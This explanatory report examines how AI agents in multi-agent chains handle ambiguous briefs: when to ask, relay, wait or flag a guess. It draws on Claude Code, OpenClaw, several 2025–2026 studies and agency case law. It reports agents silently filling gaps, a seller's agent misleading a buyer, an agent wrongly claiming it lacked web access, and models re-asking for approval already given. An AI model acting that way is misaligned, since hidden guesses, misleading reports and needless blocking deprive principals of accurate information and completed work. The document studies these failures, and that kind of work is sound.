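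According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code removes its tool for asking the user questions from ordinary subagents, even if the subagent's definition lists it. These subagents also don't see the conversation with the user. They work from a message in which the main agent summarises the task, and they can't ask the user to clarify it.

The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that inherits its parent's whole conversation and tools. It can read the user's own words, so it probably needs the question tool less than other subagents do.

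An ordinary subagent can still reach the user or other agents in some ways. If it tries to run a command that needs approval, the permission prompt appears in the user's main session. A manager who read the prompt closely could refuse an order for one-year cover, but the agent can't use the prompt to ask which cover she wants. Subagents that run in the background, as most do by default, can also message other agents, including the main one. A subagent can also finish early and put its question in its report. The main agent can then find the answer and resume the subagent, which keeps its full history.

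Whether an agent asks a question in a message or in a report, the question goes to another agent, which may answer it instead of asking the user. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation, so a question in a report from the lowest layer passes through two other subagents before it reaches the main agent.

OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through apps such as Slack and Telegram, lets some child agents ask the user directly. OpenClaw's *Ask user* explains that agents in visible child sessions receive a tool for this, but hidden subagents don't. In the web interface, a child session's question also appears in the parent chat, labelled with the session it came from, and the user can answer in either place. The parent agent doesn't have to relay the question, so it can't garble it or answer it with a guess.

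The tools also differ in what happens when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* covers applications built with the company's Agent SDK, a software kit for running Claude as an agent.

| Tool and setting | What happens to an unanswered question |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode | The harness refuses the question immediately |
| Agent SDK | The agent waits, indefinitely if necessary, or the application saves the session and resumes it later |
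| OpenClaw, ordinary question | After 15 minutes by default, and an hour at most, the agent continues on its best judgement |
| OpenClaw, step that only a person can take, such as signing in | Work that depends on the step stays blocked |

OpenClaw's guidance doesn't instruct the model to report the choice it makes after a timeout, so an unanswered question could still lead to an unreported guess.

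### A separate model that asks at each handoff

A question tool is of little use to an agent whose brief looks complete because an earlier agent has filled the gap. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, AgentAsk, that checks each message between agents and can ask a question before the message goes through, so it doesn't rely on the receiving agent to notice the problem.

Specialists labeled the messages in 824 logs from multi-agent systems to find out what goes wrong in these handoffs. They agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84) and sorted the errors into four types.

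| Type of error | Share | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | An agent passes on a wrong value as fact | A student reads a third of a 120-page book, then a quarter of the remainder. The agent takes a quarter of the whole book and reports 50 unread pages instead of 60 |
| Data gap | 29.1% | The message lacks a necessary detail | A plan for a short program doesn't cover empty input |
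| Referential drift | 27.3% | A name or symbol stops meaning the same thing to both agents | In a problem about an egg hunt, an agent mixes up two people's totals from different rounds |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | The work goes to an unsuitable agent | An "economist" agent has to say how much a tree has grown and answers "2 years" |

Data gaps and referential drift, which together make up 56.4% of the errors, are the error types closest to missing and ambiguous information in a brief. The shares of the four types add up to 100%, so they give the proportion of errors of each type, not the proportion of messages that contained an error.

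At each handoff, AgentAsk takes as input the message, the names of the two agents, their recent exchange, and either the user's query or the current subtask. It then makes up to three decisions.

1. It decides whether to ask. If it doesn't, the message goes through unchanged.
2. If it asks, it chooses an agent to question, usually the sender or the receiver.
3. It writes one short question.

In the book problem, AgentAsk asked the solver whether "one quarter" referred to the remainder after Monday. The solver corrected its answer to 60 pages before passing it on.

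The training has two stages. First, a stronger model goes through logged handoffs and records the type of error, if any, which agent to ask and what to ask. AgentAsk, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, learns to imitate these decisions. It then practises on live tasks and receives a reward at each handoff:

reward = a × e − b × max(n − 1, 0) + f

Here e is 1 if AgentAsk asks a question and needs no follow-up, −1 if it has to ask again, and 0 if it asks nothing. The variable n is the number of recent questions, so the penalty starts with the second one. The weights a and b are fixed, and f is a small bonus for using the right format. AgentAsk also gets a reward when the whole system answers correctly, and this reward counts for more as training continues.

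As written, the formula also rewards a needless question if it is the only recent one and needs no follow-up. Only the reward for the final answer could discourage such a question, but the model learned little from that reward alone. On one programming benchmark, AgentAsk raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points with all the rewards and by 0.6 points with only the final-answer reward. CIGAsk, which learned to ask about financial tables, also needed more than a reward for correct answers.

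Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems, all running GPT-4o mini, and tested them on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For comparison, they had GPT-5 ask the questions instead. The table shows the range of average gains across the four systems. Its figures for extra cost and time come from individual benchmarks on three of them.

| Who asks | Average gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra cost | Extra time |
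|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAsk | 3.3–3.5 | 3–10% | 3–19% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4–4.7 | 18–44% | 21–40% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.69 percentage points with less than 10% added to cost and time, but those figures come from different rows of this table. The 4.69-point gain came from GPT-5's questions. AgentAsk produced a smaller gain and sometimes added more than 10% to the time.

The gain also depends on the model behind AgentAsk. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B the same way and added it to one of the systems, average accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The paper's scores for an alternative training method look like a mistake, because all 20 are identical to the scores without any questions.

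More importantly for chains, these benchmarks have known answers and no absent principal. The agents usually have all the information they need but have overlooked or distorted some of it. The solver could answer AgentAsk's question about the book by rereading the problem, but in the laptop chain, no agent's instructions show what the manager meant.

AgentAsk reports that 82.5% of its questions about data gaps settled the matter without a follow-up, compared with 58.3% of those about referential drift. A matter counts as settled when AgentAsk chooses not to ask again, so a confident wrong answer could count too.

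A checker of this kind might still help with the laptop order. If it saw the manager's request beside the purchasing agent's brief, it could ask, "Where does 'one year' come from?" The purchasing agent might say it had guessed. The manager would still have to choose the warranty, but the agent dealing with the supplier would at least know the choice was open.

### Do agents ask one another unprompted?

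Unlike AgentAsk, whose only job is to ask questions, ordinary agents have their own work to do, and they often don't ask even when another agent has what they need. The largest body of evidence is in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiations.

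Each agent ran in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor and worked for its own principal. It had documents, tools or permissions that the others lacked, and no agent could complete the task alone. Agents could list the others, send them messages and wait for replies. The study shows whether agents ask for information when they can message another agent for it. It doesn't directly test whether a subagent questions the agent that briefed it, because the agents mostly worked side by side.

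Whether agents asked depended mainly on how the researchers worded the task. The lead agent tended to contact other agents when the task named the documents they held, but otherwise it often contacted nobody, although it could see who was available. In 46 runs where a lead agent in Codex sent no messages, it never mentioned the other agents.

In one of these runs, the lead had to write a memo about a fee letter without an important document, which another agent in the directory had. The lead worked around the gap and disclosed that the document had not been available, but a reader of the memo would wrongly conclude that nobody could provide it.

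When its assignment mentioned eight attached documents and it could find only four, one Codex lead did ask a colleague whether they had the others. It could tell that some were missing because the assignment gave the number. Similarly, a brief that includes "the manager specified the number of laptops and the delivery date, but not the warranty" gives the next agent a reason to ask about the warranty, which it wouldn't have if the brief just listed "a one-year warranty".

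Shekkizhar and colleagues identify kinds of failure but don't establish how common they are. They relied partly on automated labelling. They also ran each model only in a harness that suited it, so the study can't separate the model's effects from the harness's.

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), sorts failures in multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, one of which is failing to ask for clarification when information is unclear or incomplete. This kind made up 11.65% of failures in an early version of the paper and 6.8% in a later one.

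The study counted failures but not opportunities to ask, so neither figure is the share of gaps that agents failed to ask about. The study may also understate the problem, because when an agent fills a gap silently and a later agent follows the resulting instruction, the log may not show that there was a gap.

### When the answer comes too late

Asking a question doesn't help an agent that finishes before the reply arrives. Lead agents often submitted their work while a request was still outstanding, and this became more common as teams grew. Agents could wait for replies, but they couldn't tell whether an agent that hadn't replied was still working or the exchange had stalled.

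In one legal task, a lead agent asked two specialists about conflicting market-share figures. The specialist with the expert's report was waiting for the other specialist. The lead submitted its memo after getting only one reply, and the specialist with the report could no longer deliver its assessment. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1, so the score barely reflected the missing reply.

### When the agent above doesn't know

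The assistant may reply quickly without knowing the answer. Suppose the purchasing agent asks, "One year or three?" and the assistant, which never asked the manager, replies, "One year." The purchasing agent now has more reason to be confident than if it had guessed, because the answer came from the agent that briefed it. But the answer is still a guess, and if it's wrong, the mistake would now be harder to catch.

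Agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues sometimes avoided this by saying what they didn't know. One specialist, asked about a legal memo it had never seen, replied that it had only a report on an internal investigation and answered from that. Other agents answered such questions using assumptions in the request, without mentioning that they lacked the document.

The agents that received these answers did not check them independently. The researchers found no run in which an agent looked up a document or web page to test another agent's factual claim, though some agents repeated calculations.

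This matters most when one agent's mistake decides the outcome for everyone. In one scenario, a team had to find the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent could reach the web. That agent's built-in browsing tool failed twice, so it told its colleague that it had no web access and couldn't verify the result. Nobody questioned this, and the team failed. In another run, a different agent in the same position tried a shell command and found the result.

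Even an agent that notices a contradiction may accept the answer. A shopping agent wanted eight tents, and the seller's agent claimed that only two were left and that restocking the rest would take 18 days. The shopping agent pointed out that the seller's own public shipping records didn't fit this claim and asked how many tents were in the warehouse. The seller's agent refused to say, and the shopping agent gave up on the purchase, although the warehouse had 40.

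The seller had a reason to mislead the buyer, whereas an assistant working for the same manager would not. But an assistant's answer is harder to check in one way. A document or shipping record can confirm how many tents there are, while only the manager can confirm which warranty she meant if the old purchase orders are inconclusive.

Answers would be more useful if they came with their source. Claude Code already does something similar for subagents' reports, giving them to the main agent under a header stating that any approval they claim carries no authority from the user. When the assistant answers the purchasing agent, it could say whether the answer came from the manager, an old purchase order or its own judgement. If it replied "One year, but I haven't asked her", the purchasing agent could keep the question open.

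### The cost of relaying a question

A correct answer still has to reach the agent that needs it. In one customer-service run, a coordinator asked a legal specialist whether the company could offer a discount. The specialist approved it with conditions, including a 7% cap on price increases at renewal. The coordinator never passed the conditions to the agent that had to enter them in the customer database, so the final record was incomplete.

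The rule for a single question, which compares the expected loss from guessing with the cost of asking, leaves out such losses. To include them, let s be the chance that both the question and its answer survive a hop, and n the number of hops. If the agent guesses whenever the answer fails to arrive, then

net gain from asking = (1 − p) × L × sⁿ − c × n

As before, p is the chance that the agent's guess is right and L is the loss from a wrong guess, but c is now the cost of each hop. This calculation also counts the exchange between the assistant and the manager as a hop, so a question from the supplier-facing agent takes three hops.

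In the laptop example, guessing loses $300 on average (30% of $1,000). If each hop costs $50 and the question and answer survive it with probability 0.9, the net gains are

three hops: $300 × 0.9³ − 3 × $50 = $218.70 − $150 ≈ $69

four hops: $300 × 0.9⁴ − 4 × $50 = $196.83 − $200 ≈ −$3

With these figures, the supplier-facing agent should ask, but an agent one hop further from the manager should guess, and preferably flag the guess. No study has measured s or c for a chain, and the result is sensitive to both. In the next table, each row after the first changes one assumption.

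| Assumption | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $220 | $143 | $69 | −$3 |
| Each hop has a 95% chance of success | $235 | $171 | $107 | $44 |
| Hops between agents cost $5, and the manager's answer still costs $50 | $220 | $188 | $159 | $132 |
| A wrong warranty costs $10,000 | $2,650 | $2,330 | $2,037 | $1,768 |
| A failed hop produces a wrong answer, not a missing one | $150 | $10 | −$121 | −$244 |

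The $50 charge for every hop is probably too high. Most of the cost of a question is the manager's time and the wait for her reply, and an agent can usually pass on a message for much less. If hops between agents cost less, asking is still worthwhile at four hops. A more expensive mistake strengthens the case for asking even more than cheaper hops do.

The original calculation also charges for every hop, even when the question gets lost at the first one. If messages were lost only on the way up, and hops the question never reached were free, asking over four hops would gain about $25 instead of losing $3.

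In the last row, asking barely helps at two hops and does more harm than good at three, because answers arrive wrong instead of going missing. An agent that gets no answer falls back on its own guess, which is right 70% of the time, while an agent that gets a wrong answer follows it and always orders the wrong warranty. An agent in the middle that answers with its own guess falls somewhere between these cases. If its guess is also right 70% of the time, the order is no more likely to be wrong than if the answer had gone missing, but the agent that asked no longer knows that the warranty is a guess.

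If the supplier-facing agent could ask the manager directly, without a relay, its question would be worth $220 instead of $69 with the original figures. But the manager knows the assistant and may never have heard of this agent, so the agent would have to explain the order and why the warranty is in doubt.

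## What should an agent do when the principal cannot be reached?

Suppose the manager goes straight from her flight to a remote site and has no signal for three days, so she can't answer the purchasing agent's question about the warranty. The agent can wait, stop, work on something else, or order based on a guess.

### Slow, away or out of reach

A *slow* principal will probably answer, but the agent doesn't know when. If the principal is *away for a known time*, the agent can compare her return date with the supplier's deadline. A principal is *out of reach* if the agent has no way to ask her the question and get an answer in time to be useful. This depends on the agent as well as the person. A manager at her desk is out of reach for a subagent that can't send her questions.

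If the principal is slow to reply, the agent should usually send the question at once and do other work while it waits, as Wang and colleagues allow in their model. Collecting quotes while the manager is away can shorten the delay, but it can't complete the order.

The principal's answer may also arrive after the agent has committed to a guess. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a missing detail or correction reached an agent while it was reasoning about a mathematics or image problem. Agents built on Qwen models could use the new information without special training, but they were less accurate the later it arrived. On the image problems, the correction sometimes arrived after the agent had given its answer.

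Some principals reply but don't know the answer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule for this case, written for agents on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. If the user says "I don't know" twice in a row about the same item, the agent should stop repeating the question and offer three clear choices.

Someone else may be able to settle the matter. The manager's deputy might not know what she meant by "usual", but might have the authority to choose a warranty for the company. The agent could then follow the deputy's instruction without finding out what the manager wanted.

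### What each choice costs

The laptop figures from earlier still apply. The agent is 70% sure that she wants three years, a wrong warranty costs $1,000, and a question costs $50. Four more illustrative figures are needed:

- Each day of delay costs $60.
- Changing the warranty on an ordinary order costs $200.
- If the agent guesses wrong and flags the guess, there is a 60% chance that the manager notices the flag and has the order changed.
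- For $80 extra, the supplier sells an order whose warranty the company can change later at no charge.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.3 × $1,000 | $300 |
| Wait three days, then ask | 3 × $60 + $50 | $230 |
| Guess and flag it | 0.3 × (0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $1,000) | $156 |
| Buy the changeable order, then ask | $80 + $50 | $130 |

The $80 pays only for the option to change the warranty. Someone still has to find out which warranty she wants, so the last row includes a question to her when she returns.

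With an ordinary order, the agent can also buy three-year cover now, flag the assumption and ask her directly when she is back. It then doesn't depend on her noticing a line in a confirmation email. The expected cost is $50 + 0.3 × $200 = $110, the lowest of any option. The changeable order is worth its extra $80 only if changing an ordinary one would cost more than about $267, because 0.3 × $267 is roughly $80.

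Two variations on waiting are to do only the work that doesn't depend on the warranty, and to stop. The first may lose less time. If collecting quotes takes one day, her absence delays the order by two days instead of three, and the cost of waiting falls from $230 to $170. With two days of such work, it falls to $110. Stopping costs at least as much as waiting here, because the delay is the same and she then has to restart the job. Stopping is better when keeping the agent running is expensive or when nobody is going to reply.

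The ranking depends heavily on the figures. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Guess silently | Wait, then ask | Guess and flag | Changeable order, then ask | Order now, flag, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $300 | $230 | $156 | $130 | $110 |
| She lands in a few hours, so waiting causes no delay | $300 | $50 | $156 | $130 | $110 |
| The agent is 95% sure | $50 | $230 | $26 | $130 | $60 |
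| A wrong warranty costs $10,000 | $3,000 | $230 | $1,236 | $130 | $110 |
| Changing an ordinary order costs $600 | $300 | $230 | $228 | $130 | $230 |
| The supplier allows no changes at all | $300 | $230 | $300 | – | $350 |

Waiting is best when the principal will be away only briefly or the order is final. With the original figures, waiting is better than a flagged guess if she will be back within about 1.8 days. Flagging a guess without asking about it later is best when the agent is nearly certain, because a question would then be a greater burden than the mistakes it prevents. When a mistake would be very serious, a flag alone isn't enough protection because she might overlook it, so the agent should either wait or make sure it asks her afterwards.

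A silent guess is never the cheapest choice in the table. Flagging the guess saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × ($1,000 − $200) = $144, so it is worthwhile unless writing and reading the note costs more than that. Flagging a trivial detail might cost more than it saves. If the agent were 99.9% sure, the flag would save about 48 cents, and a confirmation that listed every such assumption would make the one about the warranty easy to miss.

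A flag about an irreversible step helps only if someone can read it and object before the agent acts. Liu and colleagues likewise give no credit for a warning that follows a consequential action. A flag in the confirmation email reaches the manager after the purchase, so it helps only because someone can still change the order.

In a chain, the agents in between also have to pass the flag along, as they would a question. If it survives each of three hops 90% of the time, the chance that the manager acts on it falls from 60% to 44%, and the expected cost of a flagged guess rises from $156 to $195.

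### When nobody knows how long the wait will be

The comparison is harder when the agent can't tell a slow principal from one who is out of reach. Each day of silence makes the second more likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager is merely slow, in which case she has an even chance of replying on any given day, and a 20% chance that no message will get through. After k days without a reply, the probability that she is out of reach is

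0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k)

This is 33% after one day, 50% after two and 67% after three. Over the same three days, the chance of a reply on the following day falls from 40% at the start to 33%, 25% and then 17%.

How long the agent should wait depends on what it would do otherwise. If it can only guess silently, an answer saves $300 − $50 = $250. Waiting one more day is then worth $100 at the start, $83 after one day and about $63 after two, all more than the $60 it costs. After three days it is worth only $42, so the agent should stop waiting and guess. If the agent can flag its guess, an answer saves only $156 − $50 = $106. Even the first day of waiting is then worth only $42, less than the $60 it costs, so the agent should order immediately and leave the question open.

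If the agent is certain that no one will ever answer or correct the order, flags and changeable orders are useless. It should then compare the $300 expected loss from guessing with the harm of leaving the company without laptops, and stop if that harm is smaller.

### Informed abstention

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents need a better way to pause. They propose *informed abstention*, a pause that blocks the agent's next tool call, identifies what is missing, leads to a specific next step and leaves a record. They distinguish three kinds of gap that should trigger this pause.

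| Kind of gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah, and the company has two Sarahs | Ask which one before paying |
| Verification | The agent restarts a server and can't tell whether it is running again | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that settles nothing |
| Authority | A user asks for a $5,000 bonus but hasn't explicitly approved the payment | Prepare the payment, say exactly what it will do, and ask for approval |

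The agent needs a person straight away to resolve the specification and authority gaps, and needs one for the verification gap if the check fails. While the manager is out of contact, informed abstention over the warranty therefore means documenting the gaps and waiting. This is still better than stopping without explanation, because whoever picks up the job can see what is missing. The proposal also lets the agent hand over to any human operator, not just the person who gave the instruction.

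Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend enforcing the pause in software between the model and its tools, since a model can ignore its prompt. Their software checks that the tool call contains every required field, checks the system's state, and uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user has approved the action. They tested it on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration, made up of 24 hand-written tasks and five paraphrases of each. The agent should have paused in 120 of the tasks, and in the other 24 the user had already explicitly approved the action.

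The table gives results with no policy on pausing, with a policy in the prompt, and with the software check.

| Model | Paused when it should: no policy / prompt / check | Completed approved tasks: no policy / prompt / check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% / 78% / 90% | 71% / 79% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 76% / 91% | 25% / 4% / 75% |
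| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 78% / 88% | 54% / 67% / 83% |

GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 approved tasks without a policy in its prompt but only one with the policy, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. An agent like that would annoy a manager who is present and would get almost nothing done while she is away.

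The software check looks much better, but the prompt in that condition also told agents not to ask again once a user had approved an action. Such repeated asking was the fault that spoiled the prompt-only results. The added instruction may explain some or all of the improvement, and the paper doesn't report a test of it without the software. The "no policy" condition also wasn't neutral, because its prompt told agents to proceed efficiently and "not delay".

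The paper attributes the remaining 9 to 12.5% of missed pauses to agents that declined on their own, without calling a tool. If so, those agents took no harmful action, but they also left no structured record of why they declined.

Such a check could easily miss the mistake in the laptop chain, because the supplier-facing agent's order already has a value in every required field. The check would have to run when the purchasing agent fills in the term, and would need some indication that the value was a guess.

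### Questions that carry a default

An agent that pauses to ask a question could wait indefinitely if nobody replies. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a message format that limits the wait. CHAP is a draft standard for recording how people and agents share work, including who assigned a task, what an agent produced and how a person changed it. One of its messages, the *whisper*, is a short question that an agent sends in the middle of a task, with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody answers in time.

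In one of the paper's examples, a personnel bot asks whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for a biological child. The options are yes, no, and case by case. If nobody answers by the deadline, the bot uses case by case, which commits the company to nothing. The example code saves the reply to the bot's knowledge base only if someone has answered, so the default isn't recorded as company policy.

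For the laptops, a whisper might offer "one year", "three years" and "hold the order", with a deadline of noon on Friday. If the person didn't reply by then, the agent would choose three years and place an order that could still be changed. Under OpenClaw's arrangement, an agent instead continues on its best judgement after a timeout. With CHAP, the person can see in advance what will happen if she doesn't reply, provided that the message reaches her.

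The weakness is that the asking agent can write the default itself. If the purchasing agent offers "one year" as the default because that was its guess, it still acts on its guess, only after the deadline. The log would at least record the question and the default, so a later reader could see that nobody had chosen the warranty. Shahid and colleagues also want records to distinguish an agent that declines to decide from one that has timed out or failed. An agent that declines gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority.

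*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), about a system for long scientific projects, describes a similar question, with labelled choices, a recommendation and the facts behind it. The system saves the agent's work before asking. Two other features are useful when the principal is absent. The system can look up whether anyone is waiting to answer a given question, so an agent with nobody to answer it can stop running up costs. It also does not accept a reply merely because it contains the text of one of the choices. "Three years unless it's expensive", for example, contains "three years" but leaves the agent to judge what counts as expensive. When the action is irreversible, the designers would rather the system ask again than misread an answer.

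None of this shows what works best when nobody answers. CHAP's two working implementations pass the same technical tests, which shows that they can exchange messages correctly, but Shahid and colleagues list comparative studies as future work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured whether agents paused, but not what happened when nobody responded.

The most direct evidence comes from *AM-Bench*, where the agents' questions received no reply. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for an answer can be right, even though they score the task as incomplete, and they don't quantify the harm from delay. A proper test would withhold replies at random, tell some agents how long the principal will be away, and add up the losses from delay, corrections and mistakes. Until someone runs one, the choice between waiting, flagging and stopping rests mainly on calculations like the one for the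 laptops.

### What a brief should carry

When a principal can't be reached, much of the damage is avoidable if she, or the first agent she briefed, has written down what later agents will need. Four kinds of entry matter most.

| Entry | In the laptop brief |
|---|---|
| Open points | She wrote "the usual warranty". The supplier offers one and three years, and the company has bought both |
| The reason for the task | The laptops are for field engineers who start on 1 November and will keep them for about three years |
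| Permitted defaults | If nobody can confirm the warranty by noon on Friday, order three years, on terms that allow a change if these cost no more than $100 extra |
| Assumptions already made, and by whom | The assistant assumed delivery to the London office because the last three orders went there. Nobody has confirmed this |

The first entry repeats the manager's words, so a later agent can tell if they were misread. The second entry often makes a question unnecessary. An agent that knows how long the engineers will keep the laptops has good reason to prefer three years, and one that knows the start date can work out how long it can wait for an answer.

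Defaults need the most care because a default is a form of permission. It should come from the manager or someone who can decide on her behalf. If the purchasing agent invents a default and passes it on, the next agent will mistake the guess for her instruction. *Research-Native by Construction* makes this permission explicit by having the user declare which classes of risk the system may take on without asking. The user can allow none, all or a named selection.

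When agents record who made an assumption, later agents know whom to ask about it and how much weight to give it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a record of every pause that contains the time, the blocked tool, the missing condition, the user's message, the next step and the result. This is a useful model for recording assumptions too, though it would help to add the date after which nobody can change the decision.

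Song and colleagues count placeholders as a way of flagging assumptions. An agent can put one in the work itself, and a draft order that reads "warranty: to be confirmed" is hard to mistake for a finished one.

CHAP has a comparable format for handing over unfinished work. It covers the current status, the next action, anything blocking progress and the policies in force. In one example, a support team going off shift warns the next team not to approve an agent's draft reply as it stands, because the draft looks ready to send but quotes an outdated shipping policy.

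CHAP can also record whether a person who edited an agent's work kept the underlying decision or replaced it. If the manager changes one year to three, the record would show that the agent's choice was wrong, not just its wording. The next time she writes "the usual warranty", an agent with access to that record would have a much better idea of what she means.

Even with all four entries, an agent may fill in an unresolved detail when it completes the order form, and no entry can cover a gap that nobody has noticed.

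### How the law treats ambiguous orders

People have acted for absent principals for centuries, and courts have had to decide who pays when an agent misreads an order. The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided on 30 April 1872. ICLR, a publisher of law reports, classifies it as a dispute over an order sent by letter.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) cites the case for the general principle that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction does not break the contract with the principal. If that reading turns out to be wrong, the principal bears the loss for having written an unclear order.

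This protection has limits. In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, a 1983 dispute over a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay for goods), Lord Justice Robert Goff considered ambiguity that is "patent on the face of the document". In a passage that Leggatt quotes, Goff said it "may well be right" for the agent to have the principal clarify the instructions first, "if time permits", and added that modern communications made this easier. This cautious wording may still protect an agent who can't reach the principal before a deadline.

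An instruction can also be precise and still call for a question. Leggatt describes a case from 1926 in which a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked, because the circumstances suggested a mistake. The House of Lords reversed the result on the facts, without doubting that the bank owed its customer reasonable care. The telegram resembles a brief that says "one-year warranty" alongside a note that the company keeps its laptops for three years, in that nothing is missing but the details don't fit together.

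The law also requires more caution with some relayed instructions than with direct ones. A bank must normally carry out a customer's own clear payment instruction without questioning its wisdom. But if the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that someone giving instructions on the customer's behalf is trying to defraud the customer, it must make inquiries before it pays. Leggatt explains that the inquiries guard against payments the customer never authorised. The rule concerns fraud, not honest guesswork, but a guess in the middle of a chain creates a similar problem, because the last agent receives a clear instruction that the principal never gave.

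Silence can sometimes count as consent. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the document appointing the agents could reasonably be read as letting them make provisional contracts, which would bind the principals unless they objected. If the principals did not object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed. This is close to a CHAP default, and it suggests that an agent should rely on one only if the principal agreed to the arrangement beforehand and had a fair chance to object. The manager has no signal for three days, so the agent cannot infer from her silence which warranty she wants.

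Commercial rules also try to prevent ambiguous instructions. The 1993 rules for letters of credit required instructions to be "complete and precise", but *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* notes that ambiguous ones still reached the courts.

These cases concern people and companies, so they don't establish who would pay for an AI agent's mistake, but they do suggest how to divide responsibility along the laptop chain. The assistant and the purchasing agent both saw the words "the usual warranty" and knew that they could mean either of two terms. If there was time, a human in either position would have been expected to ask which was meant, and the assistant could have asked before the manager's flight left. The supplier-facing agent saw only "a one-year warranty", and would have a good defence for ordering that.
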